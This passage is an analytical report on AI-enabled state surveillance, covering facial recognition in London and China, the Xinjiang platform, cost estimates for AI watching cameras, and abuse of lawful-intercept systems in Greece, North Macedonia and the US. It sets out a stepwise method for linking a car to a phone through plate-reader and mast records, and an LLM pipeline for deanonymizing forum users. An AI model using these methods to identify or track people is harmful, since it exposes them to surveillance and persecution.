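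The Met then tried fixing cameras to street furniture such as lampposts in Croydon, south London, with staff watching remotely and officers nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months and police made 173 arrests. The Met plans to do the same in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop until Parliament passes a law on the technology. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it cannot keep up with criminals' use of technology.

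A trial by London's rail police went much worse. They spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no direct arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). At Croydon's rate, the same number of faces would have led to more than 180 arrests. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and differences in the watchlists or in who passed the cameras may explain it. The number of faces scanned is therefore a poor guide to how useful a deployment will be.

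### Skynet and Sharp Eyes in China

China's police began building Skynet, a network of cameras in cities, in the mid-2000s. About a decade later, the government expanded another program, Sharp Eyes, nationally. It added small towns and villages and connected cameras that agencies and businesses already owned. The name refers to a Mao-era saying that the masses have sharp eyes. In some early village projects, residents could watch the cameras on their home televisions and report anything suspicious.

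In 2015, nine Chinese government bodies set a target of covering all key public areas with video cameras by 2020 and sharing the video across the whole network. American towns created their national network without any such plan. But in both countries, local authorities bought much of the equipment, and connecting their systems made it more powerful.

Connecting the systems was difficult even under central orders. *Information capacity and social order* (Chen and Greitens, 2022) examines how Chinese local governments tried to bring together information scattered among separate agencies. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei places the cameras within a much older system of police, party organizations and informants. He argues that this human organization is still essential to Chinese surveillance, and that the technology adds to it more than it replaces it.

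Widely quoted totals for China's surveillance cameras measure different things. In 2017 state television said that Skynet had more than 20 million cameras. The research firm IHS Markit had estimated 176 million for 2016, but it counted both public and private cameras, including those in shops and offices that the police may be unable to view directly. Another common figure, 626 million by 2020, seems to come from adding the firm's forecast of 450 million new cameras to the 176 million already in place, which ignores the old cameras that the new ones would replace. None of these totals measures how many cameras the police can search from one place or how many use face recognition.

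## How AI replaces human watchers, and what it costs

Nobody watches most security video. By one estimate, the United States has 100 million cameras. If one guard can watch 20 screens, watching them all would take 5 million guards at any moment, or about 21 million working in shifts. AI models can now do much of this work, perhaps for a few hundred dollars per camera per year. They can also link records from different sources to one person. But they make mistakes, and in a large population even rare mistakes flag many innocent people as suspects.

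### Work that models can take over

A model that accepts images can describe a video frame in words, such as "a woman in a gray coat enters the hall". An officer can then search weeks of descriptions as easily as a folder of documents. AI companies charge by the token, a unit equal to a short word or a small part of an image. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* found that one of Google's mid-priced models could process a full day of one television news channel for $4.55 at low resolution or $13.45 at high resolution. A newer Google feature searches a long recording for a particular moment and examines only the promising parts closely, which can cut token use by up to 88 percent, according to PPC Land.

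Speech is also cheap to process. Google charges about half a cent per minute for a model that transcribes a recording and marks who is speaking. A government that recorded an hour of conversation a day from each of 50 million adults could transcribe all of it for about $5.5 billion a year. Another model could summarize the transcripts, so officials would read only the few that interested them.

AI agents are models that go further by planning a task, using tools such as databases, and deciding what to do next from the results. Suppose an official asks an agent who attended the tenants' meeting that Ines Kowal went to. The agent could list the cars that plate readers recorded nearby, look up their owners, check whose phones stopped moving around that time, and search the street video for people walking to the hall. A detective would do much the same, but an agent could do it for every meeting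 in the city, every evening. It would still need access to each database.

In *The age of spying*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) borrows former OpenAI researcher Zoe Hitzig's distinction between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they intend. Yank-Jacobs expects AI to make spying possible with data that governments already hold. But guesses about intentions are harder to check than a transcript, because there is often no record of what somebody intended.

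### Linking records to one person

Data fusion is easy when two databases share an identifier, such as a tax number or a name and date of birth. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that US immigration authorities now receive taxpayer records, Medicaid data and airline passenger information from other agencies.

Plate readers and mobile networks share no identifier, but software can still link their records through places and times. With invented numbers, it might find the phone that belongs with Kowal's car like this:

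1. The plate reader on the bridge recorded the car at 7:42 on Tuesday. The software lists every phone that connected to the nearest mast within a few minutes of that time, which gives 2,000 candidates.
2. Another reader recorded the car near the hospital at 7:55. Only 150 of the phones were also there, mostly those of other commuters.
3. On Saturday a reader recorded the car at a garden center, where 3 of the 150 phones were present.
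4. On Sunday evening the car was across town, and so was one of the three phones.
5. The software checks for contradictions, such as times when the car and the phone were in different places. Kowal might have lent the car to her sister, so a single mismatch lowers the score without ruling the phone out. A match at a quiet garden center raises the score more than one on a busy bridge.
6. The mobile operator's records give the account holder's name and address. The address leads to an electricity meter, and the name to any other record that contains it.

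So few sightings are enough because each one rules out nearly everybody. In a city of a million people spread evenly over a thousand mast areas, one sighting leaves about 1,000 candidates. If people moved independently, a second sighting would leave only one. In reality, neighbors share commutes and colleagues share workplaces, so identifying someone takes a few more.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how many location points it takes to single out a person. They used three months of phone records from a million people, which gave locations to about a square kilometer and times to the hour. They picked random points from each person's track and checked whether anyone else's track contained the same points. Two points singled out 69 percent of people, three points 93 percent and four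 points 98 percent.

Critics had argued that such results came from small data sets and that people would be hard to single out in a large one. Farzanehfar and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of a country with 60 million people, which predicted that four points would still single out 93 percent of them. A calculation with fewer assumptions about how people move puts the figure at no less than 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a result that a person's two most-visited masts, probably near home and work, can be enough to single out up to 35 percent of users.

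Linking a unique track to a name requires knowing where the person was on a few occasions, for example from a card payment, a photo posted online or a plate reader. The method fails for anyone who leaves their phone behind, as Kowal did for the last part of her walk.

### Identifying people from what they write

Ordinary software can compare places and times but can do little with a forum post or an officer's notes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify people from such text.

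The test began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Its recall, the share of people it correctly identified, was 67 percent, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 percent. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

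The researchers also tested the agent on people whose identities they did not know. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It seems to have named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

A larger experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It had four steps:

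1. **Extract.** A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model chooses the best of the 100, or none. A more capable one then compares the chosen account with the profile in detail.
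4. **Calibrate.** The capable model states how confident it is, and the system discards answers below a threshold.

With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts, compared with 4.4 percent without the reasoning step and 0.1 percent for an older method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. A larger pool of candidate accounts gave little protection. At 90 percent precision, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts cut recall only from 68 to 55 percent.

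The more people write, the easier it is to match their accounts. Researchers took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, and tried to match the two using only the films mentioned in them. At 90 percent precision, their system matched 3.1 percent of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

These results probably overstate how easily a careful person could be found. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and may reveal more in other posts. However, the experiments used GPT-5.2 and other models that companies have since replaced with better ones. None of the experiments used sensor data, but an AI description of street video is also text, so the same four steps could in principle match it with police notes or social media posts.

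### The Xinjiang platform

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform shows how much a government can do with far simpler software. The best description of it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The group obtained a November 2017 version of the app that officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the platform, and had a security company reverse engineer it. The group could not see the central system, so it inferred parts of how the system worked from the app's screens and source code.

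The platform did not need to match people by their movements, because nearly all the data collected in Xinjiang was already tied to an identity. Drivers had to swipe an ID card to buy gasoline. Some checkpoints secretly collected the identifying numbers of passing phones. Officials entered people's height, blood type, car color and bank account during home visits. The platform filed all of this under each person's national ID number.

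It then looked for anything unusual. Triggers included:

- using more electricity than normal
- a phone, ID card or car that had gone "off-grid"
- buying gasoline for a car registered to someone else
- staying abroad too long
- being related to someone who had a new phone number.

An official investigated each alert. For unusual electricity use, the official chose an explanation from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and farming, or reported that the use was unexplained. The police in Sacramento also treated high electricity use as suspicious, but only as a sign of one crime, whereas the Xinjiang platform checked for any departure from routine.

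To Human Rights Watch, much of the system seemed to consist of simple if-then rules. But the journalists' network ICIJ describes it as using artificial intelligence to choose people for detention, and quotes an expert who says it replaces human judgment. Human Rights Watch had better access to the app, but neither organization could examine the central software, and the platform may have changed a great deal since 2017.

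Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families, and those officials also had to deal with the platform's alerts. One complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The platform generated the alerts automatically, but people still had to investigate them. A modern AI agent could do part of that investigation, for example by checking hospital and travel records before anyone went to ask why a phone had been switched off.

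ICIJ also obtained secret Chinese bulletins about the platform. The Chinese government called them fabrications, but outside experts judged them authentic. According to one bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week in June 2017. Police detained about two-thirds of them almost immediately, sending 15,683 to internment camps and placing 706 in criminal detention. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that police put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain another 5,508.

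### The cost of watching every American camera

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. He wrote in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons. His calculation has four inputs:

- There are 100 million cameras.
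- A model looks at one frame from each camera every 10 seconds, or about 3.15 million frames a year.
- Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, so a camera uses about 3.15 billion tokens a year.
- A million tokens cost $0.10.

AI monitoring would cost about $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion in total, a little over $90 per US resident. A guard earning $20 an hour and watching 20 screens would cost $8,760 per camera, nearly 28 times as much.

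Patel's figure for the number of cameras is plausible. Security World Market reports that manufacturers shipped 15.4 million cameras in the United States in 2024. If shipments had been steady and cameras lasted six or seven years, between 92 and 108 million would be in use.

In its current models, Google counts a still image as 1,120 tokens by default, close to Patel's figure. A frame of video takes 70 tokens, or 280 if the model has to read text. At 70 tokens, the cost of reading the frames would fall by a factor of 14, and the model would still have enough detail to describe what people are doing, but probably not to read a distant license plate.

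**Token prices.** Google still offers one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.10 per million tokens, and charges half that for work that can wait. Its newest budget model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, costs $0.30 per million. Patel also left out the model's output, which costs more per token than its input. Describing each frame in one or two sentences might take roughly 50 tokens.

The table shows how much these choices matter. All but the first row include a 50-token description of each frame the model examines.

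| Assumptions | Per camera per year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's original estimate | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| Older model, with descriptions | $378 | $38 billion |
| Older model at the half-price rate | $189 | $19 billion |
| The same, but only one frame in ten | $19 | $1.9 billion |
| Newest budget model at full price | $1,340 | $134 billion |

Examining one frame in ten is realistic for many cameras, because most of them spend the night filming empty corridors and parking lots. Simple software in the camera can detect movement and send only the frames that contain it. This filtering would save much less on a busy street. A government could save still more by storing the video and having a model examine it only when an official asks a question, but it would miss anything officials didn't think to ask about.

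**Transmission and storage.** At 100 kilobytes per frame, a camera would send about 0.9 gigabytes a day. Keeping 30 days of frames at an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $6 per camera per year, or around $600 million per year for all cameras. Continuous video would take many times more space. Storage may not get cheaper soon, because AI data centers are competing for memory chips. ICTbusiness' *Video Surveillance Market Grew 4.3 Percent in 2025* says rising component prices will drive most of the growth in spending on surveillance equipment in 2026. The text descriptions would take so little space that a government could keep them for years after deleting the pictures.

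The estimate's least realistic assumption is that the government can already view all the cameras. Retailers own 20 percent of the cameras in the United States, according to ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*, and many others belong to households, offices and factories. Some cameras store video only on a recorder in a back room. The government would have to persuade, pay or force millions of owners to connect their cameras.

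Starting with an existing network would be much easier. At Patel's price, analyzing a frame every 10 seconds from Flock's roughly 120,000 cameras would cost about $38 million a year. That is $315 per camera, about a tenth of what a town pays to lease one.

### Will the price fall tenfold every year?

Patel assumes that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of ten each year. His $30 billion figure would then fall to $3 billion in 2027, $300 million in 2028, and perhaps less than the cost of remodeling the White House by 2030.

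The best test of this assumption is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, the cost fell fivefold to tenfold a year, so Patel's figure is at the top of the range. But the fall depended heavily on difficulty. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

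Describing a parking lot is probably closer to the easy end, where prices were already low, but that study did not measure video. Working out from many records whether somebody is organizing a protest may be closer to the hard end.

List prices have also fallen more slowly than Patel assumes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold drop from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3 with a budget model from 2026 and finds a fall of about twofold a year. In both cases the later model was much better, so the price of a given level of ability fell faster than these rates. But Google's cheapest vision model costs $0.10 per million tokens, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash cost nearly two years earlier, and Google plans to double the prices of some mid-range models in January 2027.

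The yearly bill in 2030 depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Starting from $31.5 billion in 2026, it would be about $3 million if prices fell tenfold a year, $50 million at fivefold, $2 billion at twofold and $3.8 billion at 1.7-fold. A large government could afford even $3.8 billion. The exact rate matters more for whether others could afford it, such as a city, a company or a poor dictatorship.

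### False alarms

A government able to watch everyone would still have to decide whom to suspect. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 50,000 of whom are organizing opposition to the government. An AI system examines everyone's records, detects 95 percent of the organizers, and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. That would be remarkably good for a judgment about people's intentions.

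| | Organizers | Other adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50,000 | 49,950,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first test | 47,500 | 499,500 | 547,000 |
| Also flagged by a second, independent test | 45,125 | 4,995 | 50,120 |

Only 8.7 percent of the 547,000 people on the first list are organizers. False alarms outnumber them by more than ten to one because 1 percent of all non-organizers is more people than 95 percent of all organizers.

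A second test of the same quality could solve the problem if its errors are independent of the first test's, meaning that innocent people wrongly flagged by the first test are no more likely than other innocent people to be wrongly flagged by the second. The second test would then wrongly flag only 1 percent of the innocent people on the list, and 90 percent of those left would be organizers.

Two such tests rarely make independent errors. A nurse who works nights might switch her phone off at the hospital and often drive home at 4 a.m. One test might flag her phone and another her car, both because of the same job. Two models that use the same file would also share any error in it, such as a plate linked to the wrong phone. If the second test wrongly flagged 10 percent of the innocent people on the first list instead of 1 percent, fewer than half of the people left would be organizers. If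 it wrongly flagged 50 percent, about 15 percent would be.

The Xinjiang platform had this problem built in. It flagged people for being related to someone it had already flagged, so a mistake about one person could spread through a family. Two alerts in the same household could then look like confirmation when both came from the same error.

Rare targets also make it hard to know how accurate a system is. Lermen and colleagues calculated that their method would keep 90 percent precision, with 9 percent recall, even if only one in 10,000 of the people it searched for had an account in the database. That would require it to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people without an account, but they tested only 5,000 such people. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would have a better than one-in-three chance of finding no wrong matches, and fewer than 5 percent of the system's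 matches would be right.

A security service might find this list very useful even though more than nine in ten people on it are innocent, since it contains 95 percent of the organizers and only 1.1 percent of the adult population. No fair court would convict somebody for being on the list, but the service could follow everyone on it, stop them from traveling or have their employers warn them without proving anything.

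According to the leaked documents, Xinjiang's authorities told police to detain anyone they could not clear of suspicion, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Human Rights Watch later analyzed a leaked list of detainees from the Aksu area and, according to IFEX, concluded that the vast majority of those flagged had been detained for lawful, nonviolent behavior. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness served a purpose, because people are more afraid when they do not know what will get them into trouble.

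Errors still hinder a repressive state, because officials who investigate innocent people have less time for real opponents. If each case took one working day, checking 547,000 people would occupy about 2,500 officials for a year. If AI agents could do a first check of each person for $4, the most that Lermen and colleagues paid per search, the first checks would cost about $2.2 million.

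## Lawful intercept systems and their abuse

Phone companies in most countries must be able to tap a customer's calls when the authorities order it. Manufacturers build this function, called lawful intercept, into the network's equipment. In Greece, unknown intruders used it to tap the prime minister's phone. North Macedonia's security service used it against judges, journalists and the government's own ministers, and hackers tied to the Chinese state gained access to it at American carriers.

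### How a lawful tap works

ETSI and 3GPP, which write the most widely used designs, describe much the same parts. Suppose a court allows the police to tap Ines Kowal's phone for 30 days:

1. The police send the carrier a warrant that gives her number, the kind of data they may have and the date on which the tap must end.
2. An authorized employee enters the number in the administration function, a system that holds the list of current targets and tells the network's equipment whom to copy.
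3. When Kowal calls her sister, the equipment handling the call duplicates it. The original call goes through as usual, so neither of them notices.
4. The copy passes to a mediation device, which converts different manufacturers' formats into a standard one, adds a case number and holds back anything the warrant does not cover.
5. The mediation device sends the agency two separate streams. One carries the content, meaning what the sisters say. The other carries call data, such as the numbers, the time and often the mast that Kowal's phone is using.

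Carriers send call content and call data in separate streams, so they can deliver one without the other. US police need strong evidence of a crime to get the content. To get call data alone, a prosecutor only has to certify that it is relevant to an investigation. An order for call data is known as a pen register for outgoing calls and a trap-and-trace for incoming ones.

The system also has to hide the tap from Kowal and from most of the carrier's staff. This protects investigations, but it also leaves very few people who could notice an unauthorized tap. The administration function is therefore an unusually valuable control point. Depending on their permissions, people with access to it can add targets or see whom the police are watching. A foreign intelligence service might care more about seeing the list of targets, because it could show which of the service's agents the police have found.

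### Carrier activation in the United States, direct access in Russia

Congress required US carriers to build in wiretapping capability in 1994, through the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), because it feared that new technology would defeat wiretaps. *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the carriers' regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), summarizes their duties. A carrier must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, provide the call data it can reasonably obtain, and deliver both to the government. It must do so unobtrusively and protect everyone else's communications. The law does not let police dictate a design, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. In 2005 the FCC extended these duties to broadband providers and to internet phone services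 that connect to the ordinary phone network.

Section 105 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Systems security and integrity*, requires that a tap inside a carrier's switching premises have both a court order or other lawful authorization and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own employees. That employee usually sees the order but not the evidence behind it, so this does little to stop a tap that a court should have refused. But the employee would notice if there were no order, and the carrier has its own record of the tap, which the agency cannot alter.

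Russia's system, SORM, does not need a telecom operator's employee to carry out an interception. Operators must install the equipment, but the security services run it from a remote terminal and manage their own database of targets, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*. The equipment must also protect the intercepted data from the operator's staff.

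| | United States (CALEA) | Russia (SORM) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the tap | A carrier employee | The agency, from its own terminal |
| Who knows the target | The agency and a few carrier staff | The agency |
| Must the carrier see an authorization? | Yes | No |
| Who has a record of the tap | The agency and the carrier | The agency, if it makes one |

Russian law requires a court order for most taps, but the operator has no way of checking that one exists. According to the copy of the judgment on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, Moscow's city council discussed a related safeguard in 2008, which would have made agencies show a court's authorization when they asked operators for information about subscribers. Officials from the interior ministry and the FSB, the main security service, replied that such authorizations were classified, and the council dropped the idea.

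Roman Zakharov, who ran a publishing company in St. Petersburg, sued three mobile operators in 2003 over this equipment. He lost in Russia because he could not prove that anyone had tapped him. Few people could prove this, because Russian law does not require the authorities to tell people about a tap, even afterwards. Prosecutors may inspect the FSB's counterintelligence work only after an individual complaint, and a person who does not know of a tap is unlikely to complain. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights let Zakharov challenge the system itself and ruled that it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that Russia had legitimate reasons to intercept calls, but they saw a high risk of abuse where agencies have direct access to everyone's communications (Northeastern University School of Law, *European Court*, 2016). Russia left the Council of Europe in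 2022, so the court can no longer hear complaints about how Russia uses SORM today.

### Greece: tapping functions without their controls

The Greek case is the best documented intrusion into a carrier's intercept functions, largely thanks to *The Athens Affair* (2007), an investigation by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis. In 2003, a software update gave Vodafone Greece's exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, the functions that duplicate calls. Vodafone had not bought the separate management system for entering warrants and tracking taps, so it did not use these functions.

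Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders planted hidden software in four of the exchanges and switched on the intercept functions to listen to about 100 phones. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, activists, and at least one phone belonging to the US embassy. The copied calls went to a group of prepaid mobile phones, whose users remain unknown.

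The tapping was discovered by accident, after some customers' text messages failed to arrive in January 2005 and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. Ericsson's engineers took several weeks to find the planted software, and told Vodafone in early March. The company's chief executive had it removed almost immediately, before telling the government. This ended the tapping but warned the intruders, who turned off their phones before the police could trace them. The next day Kostas Tsalikidis, a Vodafone network manager, was found hanged at home. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Greece had not investigated his death properly.

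Other evidence had disappeared. The exchanges kept some of their logs for only a few days, and Vodafone had destroyed visitors' books under its normal rules. The government told the public about the tapping in February 2006, nearly a year after learning of it. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy, but no court is known to have tried him.

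If the management system had been in place, Vodafone could have compared the taps running in its exchanges with the warrants on file. A skilled intruder might have falsified that comparison too, but would have had more to hide. Instead, the company had the tapping functions, the most dangerous part of a lawful intercept system, without the part used to supervise them. Vodafone had not used these functions for any lawful taps. Ericsson had developed them for customers whose governments required them, and they came to Greece with an ordinary update, which shows that one country's mandate can create a weakness in another.

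### North Macedonia: a security service with no one in its way

On February 9, 2015, North Macedonia's main opposition party, SDSM, began publishing recordings of phone calls. It released 36 batches over the following months. The people recorded included the prime minister, other ministers, judges, mayors, editors and opposition leaders. SDSM said that it had more than 20,000 recorded conversations and that the country's security service, the UBK, had made them. Some later accounts misreported this figure as 20,000 people.

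The European Commission sent a group of legal experts led by Reinhard Priebe, a retired official. Their report, *Recommendations of the Senior Experts' Group on systemic Rule of Law issues* (2015), described the recordings as generally acknowledged to be illegal. The quality and number of the recordings suggested that they were made with the service's own facilities, and the UBK's former director confirmed this to the group.

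The technical arrangement resembled SORM. Each of the country's three telecom companies gave the UBK equipment that let it "mirror directly their entire operational centres". The UBK could then listen to anyone, with or without a court order. Privacy International (2017) stresses that the companies were neither involved in the interception nor informed of it. Because the UBK also carried out all taps for the police, customs and the financial police, it could interfere in criminal investigations.

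Priebe's group thought the service had apparently acted for the government to control senior officials, prosecutors, judges and political opponents. The people it recorded included some close to the center of power, where a ruler has most to fear from a plot.

North Macedonia had laws and committees meant to prevent this. One parliamentary committee that was supposed to supervise the UBK had never met. Another had met eight times since 2006, but its members had never inspected the service or collected statistics on taps. At any given time, one or two of its five members lacked the security clearance to read the interception logs, and the UBK issued the clearances. The opposition was partly to blame because its three members on the committee stayed away for over a year during a boycott of parliament.

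In the same report, the experts found stronger safeguards for call data than for the content of calls. To get call data, the UBK and the police had to take a court order to one of the telecom companies, which stored the records. Call data are usually less protected than content, but in North Macedonia they were better protected simply because a company stood between the service and the records. The experts found that call data would have been harder to abuse, but they did not establish that nobody had abused them.

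Going through so many recordings no longer takes a large staff. If the 20,000 conversations lasted five minutes on average, Google's transcription service could turn them all into searchable text for about $500.

The recordings eventually damaged the people who had apparently benefited from them. A court convicted a former UBK employee of espionage and illegal interception after a plea bargain. The head of the service and two ministers resigned within months, the prime minister followed in January 2016, and the opposition took power in 2017. An archive of a government's private conversations also endangers that government if someone with access copies it.

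Priebe's group wanted to end the UBK's direct access. According to the Skopje institute ISSHS, the group called for moving the switching equipment to the telecom companies' premises and having the companies divert a signal only after they received a valid court order. Since November 2018, a new body, the Operational-Technical Agency, has acted as an intermediary between the companies and the authorities, according to Nikolov's *Analysis of the legal framework for interception of communications and implementation thereof*. An analysis published by DCAF, a Geneva center that works on the oversight of security forces, identifies as a weakness the provisions that still allow interception without the new agency. About four years after Priebe's report, the politician Nake Culev alleged that the UBK's successor could still listen to all phone conversations and asked prosecutors to investigate, Netpress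 reported.

### Salt Typhoon: what officials confirmed

In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The intruders might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the report, *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*.

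The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in a joint statement the next month. Hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" made under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated all three points in an appeal for tips. The Chinese government denies any involvement.

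A senior FBI official, speaking anonymously on a call with reporters in December 2024, said the hackers had got into the systems carriers use to comply with CALEA (NBC Washington, *US officials urge Americans to use encrypted apps amid unprecedented cyberattack*). Those systems can contain secret orders from the foreign intelligence court, but the official would not say whether the hackers had seen any classified material. The stolen call records came mainly from the Washington area, and the FBI did not plan to warn the people affected.

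In these statements, officials listed live phone calls and CALEA systems as separate kinds of access, and did not say that the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that access to the intercept systems let the group target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. That may be right, but the FBI and CISA have not said so in their public statements.

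It is also unclear whether the wiretap mandate helped the hackers get in. In *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, calls it "widely believed" that CALEA's requirements made the attack possible. The FCC points instead to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses in the carriers' networks. On that account, the wiretap systems were a valuable find after the hackers had broken in. Without CALEA, the hackers could probably still have entered, but they would have found fewer records of police targets to copy.

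The known size of the campaign has kept growing. By April 2025, it was known to have hit at least nine US carriers over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to hundreds of companies of all kinds. T-Mobile escaped fairly lightly because it caught the intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center near Seattle and cut the cable of a compromised system.

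In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). CISA kept the report secret for four years, and it emerged through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if the report had been public, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. He may be too confident, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used a weakness highlighted in the report for some early reconnaissance but did not get in through it.

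Nobody has shown publicly that all the intruders are gone. CISA said in December 2024 that it could not predict when carriers would remove them completely, and the FCC wrote in November 2025 that attackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms had kept equipment and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this does not prove that the network's owner helped the attackers.

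### The breach at the FBI

Intercepted data also need protection after the carrier delivers them. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its own networks. The system was unclassified but held pen register and trap-and-trace data. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had probably revealed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. A number does not always identify its owner, but the records show who contacts whom, and a foreign service could search them for its own agents' numbers.

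The FBI confirmed the intrusion and said the attackers got in through a third party. The Justice Department had told Congress in early March that the attackers had used the infrastructure of a vendor to a commercial internet provider. On March 23 the department classified the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for serious harm, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China. Neither the notices to Congress nor the FBI's statement identified the attackers.

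Two later breaches of FBI data are easy to confuse with this one, but neither is known to have affected wiretap systems. In September, the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen staff records, which exposed analysts who work on electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*). In November, President Trump acknowledged a hack of the crime database that police across the country use to look for wanted people, missing persons and stolen property, though its extent was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*).

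### The FCC's short-lived security ruling

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC responded to Salt Typhoon with a new reading of CALEA. It reasoned that because section 105 allows only authorized interception, carriers must keep out everyone else, including foreign hackers. Carriers would be unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second login step and fixing known flaws. The FCC also proposed detailed security rules for carriers, broadcasters and many other companies.

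Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. EPIC (2025) defended it and met with FCC staff in July alongside two other policy groups, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute. On November 20, 2025, under new leadership, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules.

The majority objected that Section 105 covers interception "within its switching premises", while the ruling had applied it to a carrier's entire network. It also argued that courts understand interception to mean capturing a communication as it happens, so stolen files do not count, and that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which require public comment first. It added that a single standard for every carrier would burden small firms and give no guidance about which weaknesses to fix first. Carriers had promised to fix old equipment faster, tighten access and share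 information about threats. The trade associations' *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (USTelecom, 2025) said that the decision left carriers the agility to respond to complex threats.

Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, replied that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives force companies to fix such weaknesses.

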